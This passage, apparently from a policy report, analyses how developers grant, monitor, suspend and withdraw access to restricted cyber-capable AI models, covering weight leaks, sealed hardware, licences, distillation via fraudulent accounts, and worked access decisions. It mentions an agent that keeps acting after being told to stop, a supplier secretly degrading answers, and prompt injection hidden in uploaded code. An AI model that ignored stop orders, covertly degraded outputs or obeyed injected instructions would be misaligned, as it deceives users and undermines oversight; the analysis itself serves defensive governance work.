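| Removal | Confirmed abuse | The whole service |

The developer doesn't have to work through these in order. If a thief is using the firm's key, the developer should disable it at once, because the firm can get a new one the same day. If the firm notices the thief first, it should disable the key itself. Switching off Daybreak for the project may not take effect for about 15 minutes.

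In less obvious cases, the developer has to weigh the harm a suspension would prevent against the harm it would do to an honest customer. If a share *p* of such alarms is real, suspending the account is worthwhile when the first harm is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times the second. In the earlier example, that ratio is about 105 for a single alarm and 1.5 for an account with three alarms. A one-hour hold harms a customer much less than removal, so the developer can justify it on weaker evidence. Removing every account after a single alarm would cut off about 950 honest customers, nearly one in ten, to catch one guilty customer.

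A supplier can also add friction secretly, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. The model's safeguards openly sent some requests to a weaker model. But when they detected work on developing other frontier models, the model gave users worse answers without telling them. *Grounded*, an account of the model's first days, reports that Anthropic had disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page system card. Developers found it within hours. Within two days, Anthropic apologised, called the hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make every such switch visible, but it kept the restriction.

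When other people rely on the operator's results, the developer should always show that it has limited the model, even if it doesn't explain why. This can help an attacker, who knows to try another approach after seeing a refusal. But if the limit is hidden, a security firm could unknowingly receive a weakened answer and tell a hospital that a vulnerable system is safe.

### Losing a model overnight

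On 12 June 2026, customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of the US export order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern. *Grounded* reports that by 9:59 p.m., requests to either model were returning errors that directed users to Claude Opus 4.8, so customers had less than five hours' notice even if they learned of the order as soon as it arrived.

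MarketScale reports that companies in finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure lost access without warning to tools they had built into their daily work. McCann (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* that Anthropic took 19 days to restore its own services and that customers on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds would have to wait longer.

The damage was probably smaller than this suggests. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few customers can have come to depend on it, and all of Anthropic's other models kept working. A security firm that lost a model halfway through a test, after two years of using it and training staff on it, would suffer much more. The episode is good evidence of how little warning customers can get, but it is little help in estimating the harm from losing a long-established service.

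Forrester's *Total Recall* blamed dependence on a single supplier and advised companies to look into running models locally and using providers in other regions. This is harder with restricted models. If the firm loses GPT-6 Cyber, it can't immediately switch to Anthropic's nearest equivalent, which requires a separate application and a review that may take weeks. The firm should get a second developer's approval before it needs a backup, and use the backup for an occasional job so that its staff know how to work with it.

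The developer can help by deciding in advance how much notice to give for each kind of withdrawal. OpenAI has told users of its older GPT-5.5-Cyber model that it will not be available through the API after 1 February 2027, and that they should move to the most capable cyber model open to them. If a customer misses a security requirement, the developer can set a deadline to fix it. When the developer suspects abuse, it may have to act without notice, but it can still give the operator a contact and a date for its decision. In most of these cases it can leave ordinary access in place, so that the firm can still finish the hospital's report.

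A developer sometimes withdraws access because of its own mistake. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed Daybreak Blue from the individual accounts affected. It apologised, but made those users reapply under its current rules with no promise of approval. If the fault had let people in without a proper check, OpenAI had a good reason to remove their access. But it has not explained the fault in its guidance, and it could perhaps have given users a few weeks to verify again, as it did when it introduced the stricter security rules.

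These users have little chance of a successful appeal. OpenAI's support staff can't override a verification decision or describe the checks behind it. Under its general enforcement rules, however, OpenAI may give details and reasons when it acts against a customer's content or activity, and the customer can appeal with further information. An operator that depends on a restricted model needs at least this much, along with a named person who can reverse a mistake and a deadline for that person's answer.

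### Privacy against oversight

For this monitoring, software and sometimes a person examine customers' work. The security firm's requests describe flaws that the hospital hasn't repaired yet, so a log of those requests would be valuable to a thief. Anthropic found that many regulated companies must follow rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. A company that lets an additional firm hold its data may also have to notify all its customers and change its contracts.

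The error rates strengthen the objection. In the example, human reviewers would read about 1,000 innocent requests to find nine or ten misuses, so a customer might reasonably ask why reviewers should read its confidential work.

Developers reply that they need stored data to see patterns. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes a risk report in which Anthropic admitted that keeping data would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". The company still considered it essential. The AI itself can also cause problems. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop, which may become clear only over several steps.

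In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) attributed Anthropic's later decision to drop its retention rule to complaints from businesses. The decision shows that the objection mattered commercially, but not that Anthropic was wrong about detection.

The newer systems answer much of the objection by keeping the data under the customer's control. However, Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers now have to staff the queue of alerts themselves. A large bank already has people for this, but a small hospital doesn't, and it may soon stop reading its alerts if most of them are false.

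When OpenAI withdraws zero retention from a customer, it also has the option of keeping the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excluding it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. The company already makes one exception for customers who keep zero retention. If its scanner flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, it keeps the image for manual review because the law requires it to report such material. A developer could make other exceptions in the same way, by limiting each one to a narrow category and announcing it in advance.

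The more a model could help a dishonest customer, the more monitoring its customers should accept. A company that uses a general model to summarise contracts has a strong claim to privacy, but a customer of GPT-6 Cyber, which seldom refuses to build an exploit, has a much weaker one. That customer can still reasonably insist that no outsider reads its work without good cause. If it also refuses automated checks for patterns across requests, the developer should offer it a less permissive model.

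## When the product can be copied

A developer can't lower a quota or close an account on a model that runs on somebody else's machines. Suppose the hospital's security firm asks OpenAI for the weights of a cyber model so it can test patient systems without sending anything over a network. The firm has a good reason, but once it has the weights, OpenAI has to trust it to keep its promises and to keep the weights away from everyone else.

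### How weights differ from a shipment of weapons

An AI model can be copied as a file, whereas making another rifle takes a factory. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection, common in data centres, could transfer it in about 11 minutes.

Unlike stealing a rifle, copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector who counts files finds nothing missing. The only evidence may be a record of data leaving the network. Limiting the rate of outgoing data therefore helps. At a maximum of one gigabyte an hour, copying 816 gigabytes of weights would take 34 days, which would give somebody time to notice.

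Once somebody trains the refusals out of a model, everyone who downloads the altered file gets a model without them, whereas owners who modify rifles have to alter each one separately.

Once a developer has supplied a model's weights, it cannot recall them, and the operator can keep running them without the developer's help. By contrast, an exporter that regrets selling fighter aircraft can stop sending spare parts. Weights lose value as better models appear, so an old model is much safer to supply than a new one.

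### The chance of a leak

If each of *n* holders has a chance *q* of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak over *t* years is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿᵗ. If *q* is 1%, the chance over three years is 14% with 5 holders and 78% with 50.

| Chance per holder per year | 5 holders, three years | 50 holders, three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 14% |
| 1% | 14% | 78% |
| 5% | 54% | over 99.9% |

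Making each holder ten times as secure reduces the risk of a leak about as much as having a tenth as many holders. To keep the three-year chance of a leak below 5% with 50 holders, each would need a yearly chance of about 1 in 2,900. One careless holder can greatly increase the total risk even if the rest are secure. Four holders, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of a leak, have about a 1.2% combined chance over three years, but adding a fifth with a 5% yearly chance raises it to about 15%.

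The formula assumes that the chance of a leak stays constant and that leaks are independent. But holders buy the same security products and hire the same contractors, so a single flaw can expose many of them at once. If the average rate stays at 1%, these shared weaknesses make it less likely that anything leaks, because the leaks bunch together. Suppose the holders' shared defences are equally likely to be good, with a rate of 0.1% for everyone, or poor, with a rate of 1.9%. The chance of at least one leak among 50 holders is then 54% instead of 78%. The lower figure isn't very reassuring, since the developer faces either a 14% chance or a 94% chance and doesn't know which.

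Other departures from the assumptions make a leak more likely. Thieves get better at stealing, perhaps with the help of models like the one they want to steal. If each holder's yearly risk of a leak doubled every year, from 1% to 2% to 4%, the chance of at least one leak in three years would be 30% with 5 holders and 97% with 50.

Nobody has measured how often well-guarded weights leak, and 1% is only an illustration. The known leaks came from releases with weaker protection, so they don't establish that rate, but they show who leaks weights and what a developer can do afterwards.

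### LLaMA and Mistral

Meta's LLaMA leaked about a week after its restricted release in February 2023. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan and the file spread from there. LLaMA was then the most powerful language model that anyone could download. Meta had vetted the recipients, but each got a complete copy, so one leaked copy was enough to make the model public.

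Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* describes how Meta tried to contain the leak with takedown requests that called the posted copies copyright infringement or unauthorised use. At least one page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, went offline. The model stayed in circulation, and that July Meta published its successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in "the worst place of all" because the model was still relatively closed to the general public but available to any malicious person who looked for it. *Runaway LLaMA*, a comment on the leak, makes a similar point about researchers. A Stanford team held back the weights of its variant, Alpaca, while it discussed the matter with Meta, although anyone willing to ignore the licence could already use the original.

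Mistral, a French developer, had a model leak in January 2024. An anonymous user posted a model called "miqu-1-70b", and people who tried it noticed that it came close to GPT-4 on one test. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model that the company had given to a few selected customers, VentureBeat reported. Mensch suggested that the poster consider crediting Mistral, but didn't demand that they remove the model.

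In the Mistral case, the customer apparently didn't want to harm anyone, and the developer had supplied only a handful of companies. Checking ownership or criminal records wouldn't have revealed the risk of a leak. Neither leak led to a known disaster, but both models were far weaker than those of 2026, so their leaks are poor evidence of what would happen if GPT-6 Cyber's weights leaked.

### Cobalt Strike

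Cobalt Strike, a program with a longer history, lets a hired team imitate a skilled intruder inside a client's network, and its makers want it to behave much like real malware. It is subject to US export controls. Fortra, which owns it, screens every order for signs of deception and judges whether the buyer has a plausible use for the program. It also checks foreign buyers against US government lists and makes certain customers sign a statement of end use. These checks are much like the ones OpenAI and Anthropic now apply to their cyber customers.

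Criminals got round them by stealing older versions and removing the licence protection. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links ransomware spread with these "cracked" copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries. The attacks delayed chemotherapy for some patients. In the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service, the intruders took over more than 80% of its computer systems. Microsoft says hackers used cracked copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices in two years.

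In March 2023 a US court allowed Microsoft, Fortra and a health-sector security group to disrupt the servers behind the cracked copies. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* describes how they notified internet providers, which took the servers offline. Two years later, Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies observed in use had fallen by 80% and that the partners had seized more than 200 web domains. A police operation in July 2024 flagged 690 network addresses, and providers took down 593 of them.

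This is a success, but the count is Fortra's own and includes only observed copies, so it would also fall if criminals got better at hiding them. Even if the count is accurate, a fifth of the copies remained after two years of work by several companies and the police of seven countries.

An AI developer would find it hard to repeat Fortra and Microsoft's campaign against cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. A cracked copy normally has to connect to a server on the internet, which defenders can find and seize, while a stolen model can run on computers with no outside connection. Fortra and Microsoft also brought copyright claims over their code, and it isn't clear that an AI developer owns a copyright in its weights.

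### What a licence can do

Most developers that publish weights attach a licence. *Unlocking the Weights*, an August 2026 guide by the law firm Cooley, finds that these licences are increasingly customised. They may limit commercial use or the number of users, forbid certain purposes, require attribution, or ban using the model to train a competitor. For example, Meta's licence for Llama 4 (2025) requires companies to make a separate agreement with Meta if their products had more than 700 million monthly users when it released the model. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 (2025) lets large commercial services use the model if they display its name.

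Terms like these work on companies that have something to lose. A bank's lawyers will read the licence, and the bank will probably obey it. A developer probably could not force anyone with little to lose to do the same.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) explains, mostly under US law, why a developer may struggle to enforce a licence on model weights. A licence normally permits something that copyright would otherwise forbid. But weights are numbers produced by a training process, and a court might treat them as purely functional and outside copyright, in which case there may be nothing to license. The developer could still rely on a contract, but some US courts won't enforce a contract that forbids copying what copyright law leaves free. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, so it wouldn't bind someone who got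 the file from a friend. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction under its terms of use. They expect terms against competition to be even harder to enforce than terms against harmful use.

A licence does little to restrain a distant user. In November 2024, for example, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used one of Meta's Llama models to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting decisions. Meta's policy forbade military use, and the company called the work unauthorised, but it could not withdraw the model from people who had never needed its permission to download it. Within days, Meta announced that it would let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama. Until then, the ban had restrained the US agencies more than the Chinese researchers, because the agencies obeyed it.

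California's AI Transparency Act also relies on licences. Developers must require licensees to preserve the system's ability to put a hidden label in the content it generates. If a developer learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it has 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the licensee must then stop using the system. A developer that hosts the system can enforce this by cutting off access, but if the licensee holds the weights, the developer has to rely on the licensee to comply.

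Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislators should forbid harmful uses by statute and that developers should rely more on technical measures. Their doubts apply most strongly to weights that anyone can download. If OpenAI gave a file to one security firm under a signed contract, it would know whom to sue and could agree on damages in advance. Trade secret law might also help as long as the weights stayed secret, but neither it nor the contract would get the file back.

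### Guarding the file

The most influential scheme for protecting weights comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues list 38 ways to attack them and define five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop:

| Level | The attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Skilled individuals and small groups looking for easy targets |
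| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

RAND judged that reaching the fifth level would take years and need government help. In the 2025 version of its safety framework, Google matched its capability thresholds to RAND's levels, recommending the second level for models that help with cyberattacks and the fourth for those with the most advanced ability to automate AI research. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold its model weights, but said the new standard didn't cover the most sophisticated state attackers. The SL5 Task Force has been working out what the fifth level would require in practice.

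These levels describe the security of whoever holds the weights, so a developer that supplies weights has to apply them to the recipient as well. The hospital's security firm may be excellent at breaking into networks but have only 40 staff, no guards and no isolated machines. If OpenAI protected a model at the third level and the firm protected its copy at the second, thieves would target the firm.

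#### Sealed hardware

Sealed hardware lets the developer send weights to a machine without letting the machine's owner read them. The developer encrypts the weights, and the processor at the operator's site produces a signed statement of its hardware and the software it is running. The developer, or a key server it controls, sends the decryption key only if the statement is correct. The weights are readable only inside the protected processors, though the operator can still send requests to the model. If the key expires every month, the developer can also end the supply by not renewing it, although somebody has to carry each new key into a site with no outside connection. Nvidia announced in 2025 that Google's on-site version of Gemini would use Nvidia's form of this technology.

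Sealed hardware is vulnerable because the operator has the machine in its own building. In October 2025, academic researchers reported that people with physical access to a server could defeat the protection on current Intel, AMD and Nvidia hardware, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside the scope of their protections. Sealed hardware is therefore good protection against a remote thief or a curious employee, but it is much weaker against a determined owner and needs locks, cameras and inspections around it.

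#### Tracing marks

A developer can give every holder a slightly different copy, so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. Mensch said that the leaked Mistral model carried a watermark, but did not say whether Mistral used it to identify the customer. Similarly, licensed copies of Fortra's Cobalt Strike put a customer identifier in the files they produce.

The mark makes leaking riskier, which might well have stopped an over-enthusiastic employee. It won't deter a thief who doesn't mind exposing the holder, and someone who alters the weights may damage the mark. The mark identifies the organisation that lost the file, which may itself be a victim.

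#### Safeguards that survive retraining

The most useful remedy would be a model that stays safe whatever its holder does to it. In 2024, Henderson and Lemley found no reliable way to achieve this, although researchers had managed to make harmful changes harder. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues made some progress in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed much of the text relevant to biological weapons from the training data, instead of training a model to refuse questions about them. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, far more than earlier defences had. But they could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it with the request.

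This approach probably suits biology better than cybersecurity. A model can be a good general assistant without knowing much about dangerous viruses, but finding flaws in code takes much the same skill as writing good code, which a useful programming model needs. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, written by over 100 experts, still described the safeguards of open-weight models as easier to remove than those of closed ones. A developer deciding whether to supply weights should assume that the recipient can remove the safeguards.

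### Distillation

Keeping a model's weights private doesn't stop all copying. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers, which passes on part of the existing model's ability. It is a normal technique that companies use to make smaller versions of their own models, but a competitor can also use it through ordinary hosted access.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still collecting data. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

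A limit on each account won't stop distillation. Sixteen million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts is only about 670 each, which a busy security firm might send in two or three days. Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and tens of thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at one skill. The companies distilling the model bought access from proxy services, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

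OpenAI made similar charges against DeepSeek in a letter to a congressional committee that month. The News quotes the letter as describing accounts linked to DeepSeek employees, who used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from and wrote code to collect answers automatically. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, reports that OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of using unauthorised resellers.

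On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Anthropic had already named three of the six, and the agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and wrote that Moonshot had used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

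#### How much it matters

The agencies' strongest claim is that distillation is central to Chinese progress. In November, Reuters quoted a US official who said Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

A distiller may need little data. Asia Financial's *Curbing Chinese Access to US AI Models May be Hard* reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had shown that fewer than a million samples from a stronger model could drastically improve a smaller one. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries the Reuters investigation, describes a Shanghai university team that turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude may therefore have helped it more than their small share of the total suggests.

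But Reuters also found that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The Shanghai team warned that relying too heavily on distillation would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a weaker claim than equal ability when he warned of products that "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks", according to ASIS International.

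The advisory also has at least one error in its dates. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025. This doesn't refute the rest, and Anthropic and OpenAI had each reported similar activity. Still, both compete with the companies accused, and Anthropic has long argued for export controls on chips, which it says distillation undermines. There is good evidence that large-scale distillation took place, but much weaker evidence of how far behind the Chinese models would be without it.

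People also disagree about whether distillation is wrong. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, and it isn't illegal in itself. Naveen Rao, an AI executive at the American company Databricks, compared it to carmakers buying and examining each other's engines. Henderson and Lemley point out that developers trained their models on other people's content, often without permission, and now want to forbid others from doing the same to them. Using fraudulent accounts to distill a model is harder to defend than distillation itself.

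#### What a supplier should do about it

A distiller can copy only the answers it gets. Fable 5 sent many cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, so data collected from it should contain little of its best exploit work. The general coding skill in that data would still help a model trained on it to attack software. An account with reduced refusals would be far more valuable. Anthropic found that distillers often exploited the access routes for security researchers, students and start-ups, and has strengthened its checks there. Developers of cyber models should expect some applicants to want the answers as training data.

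Sealed hardware doesn't solve this problem, because the operator of an isolated installation can ask as many questions as the machine can answer. At one request a second, it would take about six months to match the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted, and nobody outside the installation would see the requests.

The agencies recommend that companies share indicators with each other and quietly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that companies can send suspects to less capable models without telling them. One warning sign is round-the-clock use. The hospital's security firm might show the same pattern if it ran an automated scan all week, so the developer should call a vetted operator's named contact before it alters the operator's answers or switches it to a weaker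 model. Secret changes are easier to justify when the developer has confirmed that an account is fraudulent.

Distillation makes hosted access less secure than it looks, but hosting is still much safer than handing over the model's weights. Distillation captures only part of the model's ability, takes more work than copying the weights, and has to be repeated for each new model. The developer can also detect it and stop it.

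### The publication test

A developer should supply a model's weights only if it could accept them becoming public. If the weights leak, the developer can't rely on getting them back, on a court stopping strangers from using them, or on the safeguards staying in place.

To apply the test, the developer repeats its assessment of added risk, but assumes that anyone can run the model and that every user has removed the safeguards. OpenAI did something like this before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its staff trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and found that it still fell short of the company's High threshold. Testing the model as released would have measured only the safeguards that an attacker would remove first.

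#### If the model passes

If a model passes, the developer has good reason to publish it. The Stanford team found that restricting such a model's weights mostly burdens people who obey the rules. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 US government report, describes the drawbacks of restriction. Outsiders can't examine the models as thoroughly, safety research slows, and companies and researchers may move to countries with looser rules. Restrictions also achieve less if other countries don't adopt them.

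Openness is particularly valuable to an operator like the security firm. With its own copy of the model, the firm can keep a hospital's records inside the hospital. No government order or change in a developer's policy can take the model away overnight, as happened to users of Fable 5 in June. Meta also argues that sharing models openly spreads its values and standards and helps secure American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *China's rush to dominate AI comes with a twist*. The same article describes a Chinese start-up that built a leading model partly on Meta's technology, so the sharing also helped a competitor of the United States.

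Supporters of openness can also argue that dangerous capabilities will spread anyway. OpenAI wrote in April that advanced cyber capability would "almost certainly" become available worldwide. If that is right, withholding the weights only delays the spread. The delay is still valuable when defenders have thousands of known flaws to repair. In a staged release, one of the options that NTIA describes, the developer could offer hosted access first and publish the weights once most of the flaws the model can find are fixed.

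#### If it fails

The test treats a possible leak as a certain one because the developer can't correct a mistake. The obvious objection is that the developer should weigh the harm by the chance of a leak, but nobody knows how to tell a holder with a 1% annual risk of leaking from one with a 5% risk. That difference can change the decision. Suppose publication would do 300 units of harm, and supplying one more holder for three years would bring 10 units of benefit. At 1% a year, the expected harm is about 9, so supplying the weights is just worthwhile. At 5% a year, the expected harm is about 43, so it isn't. If the worst outcome were a biological attack, the figure of 300 would also be a guess.

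Some exceptions are reasonable, and developers already make them. Amazon holds its own copies of the models it serves, so selling a model through a cloud platform can mean trusting another company with the weights. Los Alamos received the o3 model for a classified installation in 2025, a reasonable exception because a nuclear weapons laboratory already guards secrets at least as dangerous as the model.

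Each of these holders may be as secure as the developer. The developer already runs some risk of a leak, and if it is the only holder, adding an equally secure second one roughly doubles that risk. It should therefore make an exception only if the holder can match its security, no other form of supply would meet the need, and the benefit is worth the extra risk. When it does, it should use sealed hardware and a marked copy, and record that the model failed the test.

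Exceptions also become easier to defend with time. Because open-weight models are only some months behind the best models, supplying o3's weights at the end of 2026 would add much less risk than it did when Los Alamos received them. If an operator insists on weights, a developer can offer an older model that now meets the criteria.

The hospital's security firm doesn't qualify for an exception. It can't match OpenAI's security, and hosted access with zero data retention would meet most of its need for privacy. For the few systems it can't connect to any network, it could use an open-weight model and accept that it will miss some flaws.

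## Three requests taken from application to decision

The developer and the three organisations in this example are invented, as are any figures given without a source. The developer has two models. Anyone can buy the general model, but only vetted customers can use the cyber model, which finds flaws in software and writes exploits for them. The three organisations ask for access in the same month. Benefit and harm are given in arbitrary units, so only their relative sizes matter.

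### A security company with 4,000 customers

A British company sells a product that scans its 4,000 customers' websites and code for flaws. The company is founder-owned, has 30 testers and is accredited for penetration testing. It wants to run the cyber model inside the product and add a box where customers can type their own requests.

To see what this would add, the developer assumes eight of the customers are criminals. With the box, each could ask for exploits against anyone and do 50 units of harm. If the product returned only a list of flaws and suggested patches, honest customers would lose a fifth of the benefit, but a criminal could do only about 5 units of harm. The company could then also make customers prove they own what they want scanned, which might stop nine criminals in ten. With either version, there is a 2% chance that someone steals the company's stored findings and does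 1,000 units of harm.

| | With the request box | Flaws and patches only |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to honest customers | 200 | 160 |
| Harm by criminal customers | 8 × 50 = 400 | 0.8 × 5 = 4 |
| Expected harm from stolen findings | 20 | 20 |
| Result | −220 | 136 |

The box would be the better choice only if a criminal who had it did less than 5.5 units of harm, which is hardly more than a criminal with a list of flaws would do. That is implausible, so the developer can rule out the box without precise figures. Anthropic similarly explained that it built Mythos 5 into other companies' security products because a malicious user with direct access can try to steer the model.

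The developer finds no government objection, but the company must screen its own customers against sanctions lists. The company passes the screening checks, and they agree that its customers may scan only what they own.

The decision depends on the question about detecting breaches. If a customer typed a request for an exploit, neither the company nor the developer could tell what the exploit was for. Removing the text box solves most of this problem, but a customer could still hide instructions to the model in uploaded code. The product must therefore reject any output that isn't a finding or a patch. A criminal could also upload a widely used open-source library and get a list of flaws in other people's systems that use it. Requiring proof of ownership wouldn't prevent this, because anyone may have a copy. The product should report serious flaws in shared code to its maintainers first,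 and tell the customer once a patch exists.

Some findings can be confirmed only with a working exploit, which the company's testers can write in its own laboratory. If each customer has three serious findings a month and each takes 15 minutes, the testers need 3,000 hours a month. Thirty testers working 130 hours each have 3,900 hours, which is enough. Confirming ten findings per customer would take 10,000 hours, so the company can promise proof only for serious flaws. OpenAI's partner page, *Daybreak Defense Network*, describes a similar service at Sophos, which uses the models to verify exploit paths and has analysts review the repairs.

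To keep control after supply begins, the developer must be able to cut off one customer without cutting off the other 3,999. Copying is a smaller worry, because the weights stay with the developer and short, fixed outputs make poor training data.

The developer agrees to a bounded supply, on these conditions:

- Customers receive flaws and patches, and never a prompt box or an exploit.
- Each request carries a customer number, so that the developer can block that customer alone.
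- The company deletes findings 30 days after the customer repairs the flaw.
- The company starts with the developer's previous cyber model.
- The company pays for damage to others if it breaks the terms. OpenAI's addendum for Trusted Access for Cyber customers has such a clause, and the usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply to it.

The developer will reopen the decision if the company adds any feature that lets its customers steer the model, such as a chat assistant. The same addendum requires customers to report material changes to the information in their application, and that duty is worth copying here.

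### A hospital group that wants no records kept

A group of 14 private hospitals in Malaysia wants to use the general model to summarise patient records and draft discharge letters. Its 6,000 staff would send about 40,000 requests a day through a cloud platform. The group asks for zero data retention to protect patients.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What would it add? | Faster paperwork and little new harm, since anyone can buy the model, but a thief with a stolen key would be harder to detect |
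| Do governments permit it? | Yes, though the developer has to ask where the cloud company's chips are |
| Does the operator qualify? | Yes, but its security is only average |
| Which uses? | Clinical paperwork, with a clinician approving every letter |
| Could anyone detect a breach? | Not a pattern of requests, under plain zero retention |
| What control remains? | The developer or the cloud company can close the account |
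| Can someone copy it? | Not the weights, and a volume limit restricts distillation |

The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the US rule of 19 November requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries in the same group, with an exception for certain US-related parties. The rule doesn't forbid the developer from serving a Malaysian hospital. But if the hospital group insists that its records stay in Malaysia, the cloud company has to confirm that it has enough chips there or can get them.

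The decision in this case also depends on detection, even though the developer has no reason to distrust the hospitals. If each of the 6,000 staff had a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of letting a thief use their access, the chance of at least one theft a year would be 45%. Suppose the thief then tried 200 versions of a request for an exploit, each with a 2% chance of getting past the safeguards. The chance of at least one success would be about 98%. If a system compared the attempts and blocked the key after 20, the chance would fall to 33%. Accepting requests only from the hospitals' network addresses would stop many thieves, but not one who controlled a computer on a ward.

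The developer therefore agrees to supply the model but changes the data arrangement. The group keeps 30 days of requests and answers in its own cloud account, and an automated system checks them there, as in OpenAI's Private Safety Processing. If the cloud platform can't support this, the group can have an older, less capable model with plain zero retention.

The main objection is the work this creates for the hospitals. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of requests would raise 40 false alarms a day, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would take nearly seven hours. Because the group has declared a narrow purpose, the developer can set the detector to ignore ordinary clinical paperwork. If that reduces the error rate to 0.01%, reviewing the false alarms would take 40 minutes a day. The developer should test this before the hospitals sign, because staff will soon stop reading the alarms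 if 40 a day are false.

The group must name the person who handles alerts and a deputy. It must also replace shared logins with individual ones, allow access only from its own network addresses, and be able to write discharge letters if the model becomes unavailable. A foreign customer needs that fallback most, since the June order covered every foreign national.

If a severe alert goes unanswered for a day, the developer will reopen the decision, because it agreed to let customers hold the records only if someone at the hospitals reads the alerts.

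### A defence ministry that wants the weights

The defence ministry of a NATO country asks to have the cyber model's weights installed at a site with no outside connection. It wants to find and repair flaws in 200 military systems. It could send the code of 150 of them to a secure government cloud, but its secrecy rules require the other 50 systems' code to stay at the site. The ministry's security is about as good as the developer's. It refuses to admit a foreign inspector.

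The developer puts the benefit of protecting each system at 0.5 units, or 100 units for all 200 systems. It also has to consider what the ministry could get elsewhere, such as open-weight models. Some allies are paying for their own suppliers. The UK Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced the first two winners of a scheme for British AI companies on 2 December. If the developer refuses, the ministry will still have some help available and might turn to such suppliers.

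The written rules now make government permission easier to get. Holland & Knight report that the November rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and removed its control on model weights. But Commerce could still send the developer a letter like the one Anthropic received in June, or officials could object informally, as they did over the UK's AI Security Institute. The developer asks the officials concerned, and in this case they don't object.

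The ministry qualifies as an operator and agrees to use the model only for defence. OpenAI's terms for government customers include a similar condition. They rule out offensive operations and let contractors use the models only for the approved government work. But on an isolated site with no inspector, nobody outside the ministry could check compliance, so the developer would have only the ministry's promise. The developer also couldn't end the supply remotely unless the site used sealed hardware. It might accept this arrangement with a close ally if it recorded that it was relying on trust.

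The risk of copying decides this request. The cyber model fails the publication test because a public release would do 1,000 units of harm, so the ministry would need an exception. Its security matches the developer's, but another form of supply would meet most of its need. The developer can offer hosted access for the 150 systems, which is worth 75 units. For the other 50, it can install an older model that passes the publication test. That model would protect those systems a fifth as much as the new one, which is worth 5 units. Together, these measures are worth 80 units, and supplying the new weights would add only 20.

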